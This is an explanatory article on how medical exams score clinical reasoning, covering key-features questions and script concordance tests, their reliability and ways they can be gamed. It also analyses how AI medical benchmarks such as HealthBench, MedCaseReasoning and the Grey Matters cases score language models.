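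A third doctor writes "PE, calf strain", chooses an electrocardiogram and a D-dimer test, and sends the man home to wait for the results. This answer earns the first point and forfeits the other two, so it scores 1/3. Without the forfeit it would score 3/3, because it contains every step that earns a point.

None of these questions requires a reason. The council tells writers to test decisions and actions, and any reasons they note beside a key feature are only reminders for the examiners. A doctor who believes that only embolism causes chest pain and breathlessness together could therefore get full marks. Failing to order an electrocardiogram might expose the false rule, since a doctor certain of embolism has little reason to look for a heart attack. But a doctor who orders one out of habit would still score 3/3. Marking the rationale requires a key that includes reasons as well as decisions.

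### Evidence for the scores

Other experts tend to choose the same key features. In a 1995 study described in the *Guidelines*, doctors who ran student placements across Canada confirmed 92% of the key features the council's committee chose. When they received only the problem, the patient's age and the clinical situation, they proposed 94% of the committee's key features themselves.

Reliability is moderate, with a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.70 for a three-and-a-half-hour examination with 32 cases. The council estimates that 45 to 50 cases would raise it to 0.80, although the standard formula, applied to exactly 0.70, gives 55. Farmer and Page mention a potential reliability of 0.8 in four hours, which looks optimistic compared with the council's figure. The number of cases matters more than the number of questions, because skill on one case is a poor predictor of skill on the next.

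Between 1984 and October 2017, 457 publications referred to the key-features approach, but 293 of them repeated other work or only mentioned the idea. Overall, the evidence supports using the format to assess clinical decision-making among groups ranging from students to practising doctors. There is less evidence on the consequences of using the scores and on whether the items measure a single skill or several.

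Key features capture only part of what goes wrong in medical practice. The *Guidelines* describes the key-features approach as the best predictor of future complaints. Low scores on the decision-making part of the Canadian written examination, which consisted of key-features cases, did predict complaints to medical regulators. But low communication scores, from a separate examination of clinical skills, predicted complaints even after adjustment for the decision-making score. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication accounted for a further 9.2% of complaints.

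*Doctor scores on national qualifying examinations predict quality of care* links examination scores more broadly to quality of care. Total scores also include multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, so this link cannot be credited to key features alone. These findings are also correlations. A conscientious student may do well in the examination and later treat patients well for reasons that have little to do with the examination's format.

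Canada no longer uses the format in this examination. The Medical Council of Canada's *Update from the MCC on upcoming activities* (2024) announced that the Council would remove the decision-making component in April 2025, leaving 230 multiple-choice questions and shortening the appointment from 9 hours to 6.5. The Council said the change was meant to improve delivery and the candidates' experience, and did not criticise the quality of the scores. According to its *June 2025 update* (2025), the new examination still assesses clinical decision-making.

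### Counting the reasons that clinicians gave

AI researchers have built keys that include reasons as well as decisions. For *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with published case reports, in which doctors describe a patient and explain how they reached the diagnosis. A language model converted each suitable report into a case presentation, a list of the doctors' reasons, and a final diagnosis. This produced 14,489 cases, including 897 for testing. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and judged the listed reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93% of them.

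The model being tested reads the presentation, reasons about it and gives a diagnosis. As in MedThink-Bench, a judge model then checks whether the reasoning trace contains each of the doctors' reasons. The score is recall, the share of those reasons that the judge finds, averaged over all cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, at 64.2%, and Qwen-2.5-7B the lowest, at 32.4%. A physician checked 89 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 84. The scores may overstate how well the models reason, because each model attempted every case ten times and the researchers scored a trace with the correct diagnosis whenever there was one.

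Wu and colleagues did not measure precision, the share of a model's reasons that match the doctors' reasons, because case reports often leave out sound reasons. But this means their scoring doesn't penalize extra reasons. Models with longer traces had higher recall, with a correlation of 0.79, and recall alone can't show whether they reasoned more fully or just mentioned more things.

An example from the paper shows that a trace can get full marks despite a medical error. A patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant, and the doctors ruled out three other causes before they diagnosed schizophrenia. A small Llama model trained on the dataset gave all three reasons and scored 3/3. But it also ruled out rejection of the new liver because the patient's blood level of an anti-rejection drug was low, when a low level actually makes rejection more likely.

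MedR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that also draws on case reports, uses three scores that together cover more of these faults. Completeness is the same as recall, the share of the report's reasoning steps that appear in the model's answer. Factuality is the share of the model's useful steps that are medically correct, and efficiency is the share of all its steps that add something new. The backwards step about the liver would lower factuality, and repetition would lower efficiency. The models generally scored above 90% for factuality but often left out important steps. A long list of true, distinct but irrelevant facts might still score well, depending on how strictly the judge defines adding something.

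OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has a separate key for each of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is the total points for those criteria divided by the positive points available. Suppose a key for the man with the swollen leg gives 10 points for urging an immediate test for embolism, 5 for explaining why the leg matters, and −8 for suggesting he wait until tomorrow. A muddled response that does all three scores 7/15, or 47%. The negative criterion works like a killer response, except that it takes away only part of the credit. Both catch only errors that the key's writers thought to include.

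### What counted as a failed differential diagnosis

A strict key can also make good answers look bad. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. This is the test that Jiang and colleagues discuss. Each case moves in stages through possible diagnoses, tests, final diagnosis and management, and each question asks for every option that applies. The models answered in their own words, and a medical student matched each answer to the options in the manual.

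Rao and colleagues preferred published cases partly because, they write, benchmarks such as HealthBench use language models to generate both the cases and the rubrics. Language models did generate many of HealthBench's conversations, but physicians wrote its rubric criteria.

The most widely repeated result was the failure rate for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, which often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. A list with five of the six correct diagnoses failed, even if it included the disease that the patient had. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* nevertheless reported the result as the models being unable to give appropriate lists more than 80% of the time.

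Such a rule fails many fairly good answers. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so it fails about 80% of the time.

The models' overall accuracy, which appears to include partial credit, ranged from 81% to 90%. The models were still weaker at differential diagnosis on that measure, scoring about 21 percentage points lower than on final diagnosis in a regression. But the 80% figure does not measure the share of lists that would have misled a doctor. The comparison between stages may also be uneven, because a question about the final diagnosis probably has fewer correct options to find.

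The researchers also combined accuracy in five areas, the four stages plus miscellaneous questions, into one score. They plotted the five values on a radar chart and calculated the area of the shape as a share of the largest possible one. This works out as the average product of neighbouring values:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

They argue that this score separates models better than accuracy does because it ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 across the models. Most of that extra spread comes from multiplying fractions. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.81 in every area would score 0.66, and one with 0.90 would score 0.81. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

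### Sound answers that the key leaves out

The invented key for the man with the swollen leg gives no credit for an ultrasound scan of the leg, though a doctor could defensibly start with one. Finding a clot in a deep vein there would usually be reason enough to treat a man with these symptoms for embolism. A doctor who chose the scan would therefore lose a point for a defensible decision.

Official keys can have the same fault. The main sample case in the *Guidelines* concerns a woman who is bleeding late in pregnancy, possibly because the placenta lies over the cervix. Candidates earn a point for ordering a pelvic ultrasound and lose it if they choose an ultrasound with a vaginal probe. Obstetric guidelines now recommend the vaginal probe because it is safe and locates the placenta more accurately. The same key gives one point for not choosing a manual pelvic examination and another for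 not sending the woman home. As printed, it would give a blank answer two of the four points. A benchmark with many criteria that give points for not choosing something would reward a model for refusing to answer.

Examiners can find some of these gaps before the test. The council suggests first trying menu questions in written form to collect wrong answers for the menu. This would also reveal good answers that the question writers had missed. Farmer and Page recommend review by colleagues who have not seen the problem before. MedCaseReasoning is less protected against such gaps because its key contains only what a report's writers happened to include. Wu and colleagues therefore describe recall as adherence to patterns of reasoning observed among clinicians, with no single gold standard.

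The opposite fault is to give credit for mentioning a point without using it. Suppose a scoring key for rationales has the item "mentions the swollen leg". Someone who writes "chest pain, breathless, left leg swollen, order scan" earns the mark without explaining why the leg matters. Someone who wrongly writes that the swelling makes embolism less likely also earns it. A better item would be "says that the swollen leg makes embolism more likely". An examiner could also require the reason, but experts who consider it too obvious to state would then lose marks.

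### The Grey Matters cases and the reward for listing

The dispute over listing centres on a much-quoted comparison between doctors and an AI model. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview five management cases known as "Grey Matters". Each case describes a patient based on a real one and asks what to do next. In an earlier study, 25 physician experts had helped develop the cases and scoring rubrics. Two physicians marked one model response per case.

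| Who answered | Median score in the preprint |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 34% |

The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports a score of 89% for o1-preview. The physicians' scores came from the earlier study, which collected 375 responses from them, so different graders may have applied the rubrics differently.

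A commentator writing as allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the rubric rewarded long lists. One question asks how to investigate unintended weight loss, and its rubric spreads 19 points over 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. An answer loses no points for unnecessary or wrong tests. A question about antibiotics gives no points for certain wrong choices, but most of the example rubric only adds up points for what the answer includes. The model wrote much longer answers than the physicians, so it had more chances to score.

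This flaw in the rubric makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, but it probably does not explain the whole gap. GPT-4 is also a language model that writes at length, yet it scored less than half as high as o1-preview on the same cases. Listing could account for that difference only if o1-preview listed far more than GPT-4 did.

allenlimd also argues that the model's advantage was small or absent wherever the marking rewarded focused judgement. One example is a set of six diagnostic cases in which its lead over physicians with conventional resources was not statistically significant. But the estimated lead was 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 41. Six cases are too few to show that a lead of that size is absent. The rubric for those cases also added up points, for possible diagnoses and for the findings that supported or opposed them.

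Better evidence comes from an emergency department experiment in the same paper, which limited everyone to five possible diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and two physicians the records of 79 real patients. Two other physicians, who did not know who had written each list, judged whether it contained the right diagnosis or something very close. Using only the first nurse's notes and basic measurements, o1 succeeded for 66% of patients and the physicians for 54% and 48%. By the time of admission to hospital, the figures were 80%, 76% and 68%. So o1 still led when the number of diagnoses was capped, but by much less than on the Grey Matters cases. The tasks differ too much to show how much of the Grey Matters gap came from listing.

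The researchers qualified their claims more in the *Science* version than in the preprint. In the preprint, they called the model superhuman in the title and reported superhuman performance in every experiment, but acknowledged that they had tested only six aspects of clinical reasoning and that decisions in an emergency department often concern urgency and immediate treatment more than diagnosis. The *Science* title drops "superhuman". In the discussion, as allenlimd quotes it, they warn that existing benchmarks "may therefore overstate the performance of AI models" on the messy data of real clinical work. They also concede that the gains were not robust for the six diagnostic cases or for diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

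### What a penalty would cost

Examiners could answer the objection in several ways, and their choice can change who scores higher. Suppose a rubric has 22 items worth one point each. A doctor's answer lists eight suggested tests, all on the rubric. A model's answer lists 40, of which 19 are on the rubric and 21 are not.

| Marking rule | Doctor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the points | 36% | 86% |
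| Subtract half a point for each extra test | 36% | 39% |
| Subtract one point for each extra test, with a minimum of 0 | 36% | 0% |
| Combine precision and recall into F1 | 53% | 61% |
| Forfeit everything for more than 12 tests | 36% | 0% |

The two answers are the same in every row. Each rule implies a different judgment about how bad an unnecessary test is compared with a missed one, and examiners need to make that judgment on clinical grounds before they see the scores.

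Capping the number of items is the easiest remedy because nobody has to judge the extra ones. But candidates can infer from a visible limit roughly how many answers the examiner wants, and sensible steps that earn no points count toward it. A strict limit also penalizes one extra test as heavily as twenty. Marking only the first ten or twelve items would avoid that problem and reward candidates for putting the most important steps first. But some patients need many tests, so the limit has to vary with the case.

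Subtracting points is more precise but takes more work. Experts must decide whether each unlisted test is useful, harmless, wasteful or dangerous, and they may disagree. If they penalise everything outside the key, they also penalise sound answers. F1 has this problem too, which is why Wu and colleagues avoided measuring precision. Farmer and Page warn that penalties may also favour cautious candidates. A developer could likewise train a model to withhold uncertain but useful suggestions.

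Forfeits for dangerous actions require fewer judgements, but they don't penalise waste. Most of the unnecessary tests for a patient with weight loss would waste money and time and cause discomfort without putting the patient in immediate danger.

Candidates need to know any scoring rule before they answer. Regrading the Grey Matters responses with a cap would show how much the gap depends on the length of the lists, but it would not make the comparison fair. Neither the model nor the physicians were told to choose their ten most important steps, and a physician who knew that extra tests could only add points might have written a longer list.

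## Scoring against a panel of experts who disagree

A key-features examination works only if its writers agree on what a good answer contains. When experienced doctors disagree, examiners can instead ask a panel of them the question and score each answer by how many members chose it. The script concordance test (SCT), which Bernard Charlin of the University of Montreal and colleagues described in 2000, works this way.

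### From vignette to answer

The man with the swollen leg comes from an SCT question that Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, use to illustrate the format. It has four parts:

- Vignette: a 45-year-old man comes to the emergency department after five hours of chest pain and shortness of breath.
- Hypothesis: you are thinking of pulmonary embolism.
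- New finding: his right leg is swollen, with dilated veins.
- Answer: embolism is now much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither less nor more likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2).

An answer of 0 means the finding has no bearing on the hypothesis, not that the candidate is undecided. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) point out in *Script Concordance Tests* that novices find it hard to say a finding doesn't matter, because this takes experience.

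The hypothesis can also be a test or a treatment. Fournier and colleagues give the example of a CT scan for suspected embolism in an elderly patient with a history of slightly impaired kidney function. The contrast dye could damage the kidneys, but the scan could confirm or rule out the embolism, so the answers run from "strongly contraindicated" to "strongly indicated". A vignette usually has about three questions, and candidates must answer each one without using the findings in the others.

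The wording of the scale can change which answer a doctor chooses. In the invented figures for this patient, the swollen leg raised the probability of embolism from 15% to 41%. On the scale above, a doctor who believed this would choose +1 or +2. *Script concordance testing*, a guide for educators (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013), labels +2 "certain or almost certain", so the same doctor would have to choose +1. *Using the script concordance test to assess clinical reasoning skills* (Wan, 2015) prefers "much more likely", since a few pieces of information rarely make a diagnosis certain. Fournier and colleagues suggest labels from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with "neither likely nor unlikely" in the middle. Those labels describe how probable the disease is now, not how much the finding changed its probability, so 41% would fit 0 or even −1.

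The SCT covers only a small part of clinical reasoning. Lubarsky and colleagues concede that it is somewhat misleading to say that the test evaluates clinical reasoning, because the question supplies both the hypothesis and the finding. Candidates only have to interpret the finding, not give a rationale, so a computer can instantly score answers from a student or a language model.

### Illness scripts

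The test takes its name from a theory of how people store knowledge. A script is a set of linked expectations about a familiar kind of situation. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a restaurant, where people expect to see waiters and plates, so they would immediately notice an elephant in the corner. Doctors have illness scripts, which link the conditions that make a disease likely, the fault in the body, and the symptoms and signs that follow. A script for pulmonary embolism might link recent surgery, a clot that travels from the leg to the lungs, and sudden breathlessness.

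According to the theory, a patient's appearance and first words bring one or more scripts to mind, usually without conscious effort. The doctor then checks whether each new finding fits, and an SCT question imitates this step. For example, a young woman with a one-sided headache may make a doctor think of migraine, but an unexpected fever brings up a competing script for brain abscess.

Doctors build their scripts from their own training and patients, so two experts can have different scripts for the same disease. The SCT's designers expect experts to disagree about uncertain cases and assume that a minority answer may still have clinical value. If the panel met and agreed on a single answer, a student who chose the answer that two of the ten experts had originally preferred would get no credit.

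Keeping some disagreement also improves measurement. Fournier and colleagues report that questions on which the panel's answers vary separate candidates by experience better than questions on which the panel agrees. A question with a unanimous panel works like an ordinary multiple-choice question and often tests textbook knowledge. But if the experts' answers are spread evenly over the whole scale, the differences in credit are mostly noise.

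It is less clear how candidates choose an answer. They might judge how typical the finding is of the disease, or how much it changes the disease's probability. Breathlessness is typical of both embolism and pneumonia, so it does little to show which of the two a patient has. A candidate who judges typicality could choose +2 where one who judges probability chooses 0.

### The scoring formula

Each panel member takes the test alone, under the same conditions as the candidates. The answer chosen by the largest number of experts is the modal answer, and the credit for any answer is:

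credit = number of experts who chose the answer / number of experts who chose the modal answer

Suppose ten experts answer the question about the swollen leg: one chooses 0, two choose +1 and seven choose +2. Wan and colleagues use this hypothetical split to explain the scoring.

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts choosing the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Calculation | 0/7 | 0/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 7/7 |
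| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1 |

Dividing by seven instead of ten gives the panel's most common answer full credit, so every question has a maximum of one point however much the panel disagrees. The candidate's total score is the average credit per question, multiplied by 100.

The credit for a minority answer depends on how large the majority is. In the 2013 guide's example, two of 15 experts choose 0, eight choose +1 and five choose +2. A third of the panel chooses +2, but that answer earns 5/8, or 0.625.

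This method, known as aggregate scoring, is older than the SCT. In *Objective measurement of clinical performance*, Norman (1985) used it for encounters with simulated patients, comparing the items a student listed for diagnosis, investigation and management with those listed by a criterion group.

An answer can reveal little about the reasoning behind it, as the doctor who wrote the only-cause rationale shows. Under this doctor's false rule, embolism is already certain, so the swollen leg can't make it more likely. On a scale that measures change in likelihood, the logical answer is 0, which earns 0.14. But if +2 is labelled "certain or almost certain", the doctor would choose +2 and get full credit for the same false belief.

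### Why experts score well below 100

A candidate can score 100 only by choosing the modal answer to every question. Experts don't do this, because the key records their own disagreements. In the example with ten experts, seven get 1 point, two get 0.29 and one gets 0.14. Their average is 0.77, so if every question split the panel this way, the experts would average 77 out of 100.

Real panels score about the same. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) write in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* that nobody, not even a panel member, reaches 100 in practice, and that panels in other specialties generally averaged in the 80s. Their own panel of radiation oncologists averaged 76.7, with a top score of 90.2. Iravani, Amini and colleagues (2016) report in *The validity and reliability of script concordance test in otolaryngology residency training* that ear, nose and throat experts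 averaged 78.2.

A score of 70 therefore measures how closely the candidate agrees with the panel, not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues point out in *Assessment in the Context of Uncertainty Using the Script Concordance Test* that a raw score has meaning only alongside the panel's mean and standard deviation (how widely scores spread around the mean). The radiation specialists' standard deviation was 6.1, so a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who scored 70 would be about 1.1 standard deviations below their mean.

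Examiners often set the pass mark as a number of standard deviations below the panel's mean. One proposal is two, which would be 64.4 on the radiation test. For medical students, examiners may go down to four, which would be 52.1. Both choices are somewhat arbitrary, and Lubarsky and colleagues acknowledge that such a pass mark doesn't define competence clearly. They suggest an alternative based on an imaginary borderline candidate who rules out every answer that no expert chose and picks at random from the rest. On the question about the swollen leg, this candidate would average (0.14 + 0.29 + 1)/3, or 0.48.

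### Building a test

Fournier and colleagues recommend that two people write the questions, because larger groups tend to get stuck on trivial details. The writers start from patients they have recently seen whose problems had at least two plausible diagnoses or plans. They also need to spread the best answers across the whole scale. Otherwise, candidates may notice that extreme answers rarely earn credit and stop choosing them.

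Both guides cite research that found a high-stakes examination needs a panel of at least 15 members. Adding members beyond 20 makes little difference, and scores may become unreliable with fewer than ten. There is no agreed definition of an expert, so Lubarsky and colleagues advise examiners to follow the profession's own standards, such as certification or years of practice. Fournier and colleagues prefer doctors with broad experience in the field to narrow specialists, because the panel should represent the profession the candidates hope to join.

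A test needs about 25 cases with three questions each to reach a Cronbach's alpha between 0.75 and 0.80. Most people can answer 60 to 90 questions in about an hour. The Canadian key-features examination took much longer and had a slightly lower alpha.

Examiners should write about one and a half times as many questions as they need, because published tests have lost a quarter of their questions on average after candidates took them. Examiners first look at how the panel answered. Wan advises them to revise a question that splits the panel between −2 and +2, and to discard it if the new version does too. They should also discard questions with answers spread evenly over the scale. A single stray answer matters less, and removing such answers had no significant effect on reliability when the panel had more than 15 members. Examiners then check whether candidates who did well on each question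 also did well on the whole test, and consider dropping questions where this relationship is weak or absent.

This filtering limits how much disagreement the test can keep. Suppose a question asks whether the swollen leg makes a D-dimer blood test more or less useful. Doctors who now think embolism is highly likely would answer "much less useful", but those who still think the probability is intermediate would not. If the panel divided evenly between these views, the examiners would probably rewrite or drop the question, although both views are defensible. The finished test therefore mostly contains questions on which experts differ in degree.

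### What the published evidence supports

In their review *Script concordance testing* (2011), Lubarsky, Charlin and colleagues sorted research on the test by the five sources of validity evidence. They found support for the test's content, because writers had clear guidelines for making realistic, uncertain cases, and for its internal structure, because scores had high internal consistency. Evidence on response process and consequences was weak. They concluded that published research generally supported using the test to assess how people interpret clinical data under uncertainty, but that users needed to check each new test and setting. A later review, *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* (2013), raised three major objections that earlier research had not considered.

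The 2011 review also found that SCT scores correlate poorly with scores on tests of factual knowledge, as the designers would expect if the two measure different things. Wan cites a correlation of 0.22 with multiple-choice scores. But a low correlation is weak evidence that the SCT measures reasoning, because an unreliable test would also correlate poorly with other tests.

Lambert and colleagues report some of the strongest reliability figures. They gave 90 questions on lung, urological and breast cancer to 155 people in Quebec: 70 medical students, 38 residents in radiation oncology and 47 specialists. The specialists also served as the scoring panel. After the researchers removed 20 questions, alpha was 0.90. Mean scores were 51.6 for students, 71.2 for residents and 76.7 for specialists.

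The alpha may overstate how reliable the test would be in other uses. The researchers seem to have calculated it for all three groups together, in which case the large gap between students and specialists would have raised it. The test might distinguish between residents less reliably. The researchers also used the same people's answers to choose which questions to keep. They kept those on which people with high totals did better, and since specialists had the highest totals, this probably favoured questions that separated the groups. Testing new participants would have been a fairer check.

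At the other extreme, Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students*, found an alpha of only 0.31 among about 520 students in Lille. Their test had nine questions on cardiology, with a panel of 12 experts, and nine on gynaecology, with a panel of 10. The students knew it wouldn't count towards their grade. Much of the poor result is explained by how short the test was. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, 75 questions of the same quality would have an alpha of about 0.65, still below the recommended range.

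Nseir and colleagues also compared SCT scores with scores on short-answer questions about clinical cases. In cardiology, 91% of the students who passed the short-answer examination and 91% of those who failed it scored at least half marks on the SCT. They concluded that medical schools should not use the SCT to grade fourth-year students. But half marks is an arbitrary cutoff, since SCT scores don't measure the percentage of correct answers, and nearly everyone reached it. The reported correlations don't resolve the question either, because the cardiology figures are inconsistent. The paper gives an r² of 0.57 with a p-value of 0.047, but with 519 students an r² that large would have a p-value far below 0.001.

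### What a rise with experience can show

Much of the support for the SCT comes from evidence that scores tend to rise with training. The radiation oncology study and Iravani and colleagues' test, which also included residents, provide some of this evidence. *Script concordance test in medical schools in Brazil* (Roberti, Roberti and colleagues, 2016) adds evidence from students. *Construct validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2019) compared students with registrars, who are junior doctors training for general practice, and with experienced general practitioners. It also followed five cohorts of students from the penultimate to the final year of medical school.

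| Study | Mean scores, from least to most experienced |
|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | Students 51.6, residents 71.2, specialists 76.7 |
| Iravani and colleagues | Residents 68.4, experts 78.2 |
| Roberti and colleagues | Pre-clinical students 51.6, clinical students 63.4 |
| Wan and colleagues, three groups | Final-year students 64.9, registrars 68.4, general practitioners 70.4 |
| Wan and colleagues, student cohorts | Penultimate year 64.0, final year 68.9 |

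Each study used its own questions and panel, so only scores within a row are comparable.

A consistent rise in scores with experience is good evidence that the scores are not just noise. If experienced doctors had scored no better than students, the claim that the test measures a skill learned in practice would be hard to defend. But as doctors train, they also learn more facts and pick up the habits of their profession, and either could bring their answers closer to a panel's. In the radiation oncology study, one medical student scored 74.9, close to the specialists' average, after a month in radiation oncology and a month in medical oncology. The student might have learned to reason better about cancer in those two months, or might only have learned more facts about it.

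The scoring also favours experienced doctors because they write the key. Lambert and colleagues marked their specialists against a key that included the specialists' own answers, and removed three specialists with unusually low scores from the group. Including an expert's own answer matters most in small panels. In the example with ten experts, leaving out each expert's own answer when scoring them would lower the panel's average from 77 to 73.

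The general practitioners in the 2019 study are a better test, because a separate panel of 17 specialists set the scoring key. They still outscored the students by 5.5 points, even though the students had more practice with the format and were sitting a real examination. But there were only 13 general practitioners, and the registrars' scores did not differ significantly from either group's. The panel averaged 79.4, nine points above the general practitioners, so a panel's average may be too high a standard for other experienced doctors.

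Differences in practice and motivation can reverse the usual order. Wan and colleagues describe another Australian medical school where sixth-year students scored lower than fifth-year students. The sixth-years had less experience with the format and were taking a practice test, while the fifth-years' examination counted.

Even a perfectly consistent rise in scores would only show that people agree more with experienced doctors as they gain experience, not that the experienced doctors were right. If a profession shared a mistaken belief about the swollen leg, students would score higher as they learned it.

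### The reasons behind the answers

The more direct approach is to ask candidates to explain their reasoning. In a 2020 study, Wan and colleagues had 209 medical students take online practice tests and write down their reasoning for each question before choosing an answer. The students gave 2,695 responses across 38 questions. The researchers then compared each explanation with the reasoning of a panel of 15 experts.

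| Credit for the answer | Responses | Student's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | Matched the experts' in 1,673 (99.6%) |
| Partial | 700 | Matched the experts' in 696 (99.4%) |
| None | 315 | Faulty in 312 (99.0%) |

Only ten answers earned credit despite faulty reasoning. The paper also lists five answers that got no credit despite sound reasoning, although its totals allow for only three. In two of the five, the student picked the wrong number by mistake. In the other three, no expert had chosen the student's answer.

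These results suggest that students seldom get credit by luck or through a plain misconception, at least on questions like these. But the study's first author, Wan, judged all the explanations alone. The paper doesn't report that anyone hid the students' chosen answers from Wan, and knowing that an answer had earned credit could make a vague explanation look sound. Without a second coder, the study also can't show how often another expert would have agreed.

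The first two rows also raise a doubt about the scoring, because by Wan's coding, students who got partial credit reasoned correctly about as often as students who got full credit. An explanation such as "a clot in the leg could have travelled to his lungs" supports both +1 and +2, yet in the example with ten experts one answer earns 0.29 and the other 1. Either the coding was too coarse to detect a real difference in reasoning, or students lost credit for another reason, such as how they use the words "much more".

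The choice of questions also made a high match more likely. The cases were simple, and the researchers had revised or discarded any question on which the panel's answers split into two groups or spread evenly over the scale. Wan and colleagues think the simple cases probably explain why so few students disagreed with the panel. The study therefore provides little evidence about the harder cases where experts disagree most and evaluators most need a panel.

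Even simple cases could be ambiguous. One described a 45-year-old man with three days of pain in the upper abdomen and asked whether relief from antacids made an endoscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera, more or less appropriate. Most experts chose −2, because the procedure is invasive and he had no warning signs. Students who assumed the pain kept coming back chose +1 or +2 and got no credit. The researchers describe them as "a significant number" and class their reasoning as sound, but count only three such responses in the whole study. They later added to the case that the man had never had similar pain before.

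Writing an explanation first may also have changed the answers, because having to justify a choice gives candidates a reason to think it through. In an ordinary SCT, they can go with a first impression. In an earlier study by Power and colleagues, trainees in children's medicine also wrote explanations. According to Wan and colleagues, these showed that some trainees reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning, some reasoned soundly but earned less than full credit, and some misread questions.

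Wan and colleagues suggest that examiners could also mark the explanations in high-stakes examinations. This would expose the false rule in the only-cause rationale whichever number the doctor chose, but someone would have to read and judge every explanation.

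## How script concordance scores mislead

A candidate can score fairly well on a script concordance test without weighing the findings, because some answers on the scale score higher than others on average. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* (2013), Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage described this fault and two others: the scoring formula can credit contradictory answers, and the usual reliability figures leave out error from the panel. They concluded that they could not recommend the formula. Defenders of the test have since answered part of this criticism, while other researchers have questioned what the test measures.

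### Answers that earn credit without reasoning

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalysed a kidney-medicine script concordance test that 85 people had taken for *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods* (Bland, Kreiter and Gordon, 2005). They changed every answer of −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1, as if nobody had used the ends of the scale. The mean score rose from 49.5 to 69.2, according to *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing by optimising and balancing items* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2018). A candidate who answered 0 to all 40 questions would have scored 57.6, higher than most of the real candidates.

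An obvious objection is that the scoring key came from only eight experts, too few for it to be stable. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) raised this point in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, then repeated the check on three published exams with larger panels.

| Exam | Panel members | Always answering 0 | Random answers | Real candidates' means |
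|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 42 | 52.2 | 35.8 | Clerks 51.6, residents 71.2 |
| Neurology | 16 | 53.2 | 35.9 | Clerks 63.6, residents 70.3 |
| General surgery | 21 | 51.7 | 42.6 | Residents 68.1 |

Larger panels did not remove the problem. In radiation oncology, always answering 0 scored slightly higher than the average clerk who took the test honestly. With a pass mark two standard deviations below the candidates' mean, a candidate who always answered 0 would have passed in radiation oncology and neurology and narrowly failed in surgery. On the radiation oncology test, the more lenient pass mark for medical students is about 52, almost exactly the score from always answering 0.

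The middle of the scale pays well because experts' answers tend to cluster, so the answers next to the modal one usually earn partial credit. An answer of 0 has a neighbour on each side, while −2 has only one. On the radiation oncology test, the modal answer was −2 for 6% of questions, −1 for 38%, 0 for 24%, +1 for 22% and +2 for 10%. Suppose that an answer next to the modal one always earns 0.4, and anything further away earns nothing:

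always 0: 0.24 + (0.38 + 0.22) × 0.4 = 0.48

always −2: 0.06 + 0.38 × 0.4 = 0.21

The 0.4 is invented, but the first result is close to the real 52.2. The same arithmetic suggests that 0 is not always the best answer to repeat. In the surgery exam, −1 was the most common answer to 40% of questions, and always answering −1 would score about 61 on this assumption. Lubarsky and colleagues tested only 0, so they may have understated how high a single repeated answer can score.

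They found no sign that anyone had used the strategy, since real candidates chose 0 for between a fifth and a third of their answers. In *The script concordance test*, a commentary on their study, Custers (2018) agrees that nobody is likely to answer 0 throughout, but expects candidates to choose it when they are unsure. A candidate who knew the modal answer to 40% of the radiation oncology questions and put 0 for the rest would score about 71, the same as the average resident, if 0 earned its usual average on those remaining questions.

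Some real candidates avoid the ends of the scale. In *Association between candidate total scores and response pattern in script concordance testing*, Wan, Duggan and colleagues (2017) studied 660 medical students and found this tendency in 55% of the lowest-scoring quarter and 30% of the highest. The weaker students may have been less confident, or the habit may have lowered their scores, because Wan's medical school had by then begun writing exam papers on which avoiding extremes loses marks. The finding therefore does not show that weak students were gaming the test.

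### Changing the mix of questions

Examiners can make these strategies less effective by choosing questions with different modal answers. Lubarsky and colleagues removed the questions with a modal answer of 0 from the radiation oncology test one at a time. Once only six of the original 22 were left (7% of the test's original 90 questions), a test-taker who always answered 0 would have scored more than two standard deviations below the mean. Alpha fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. The paper's abstract gives the limit as 10%, but that test-taker would still have passed with nine such questions, which is exactly 10%.

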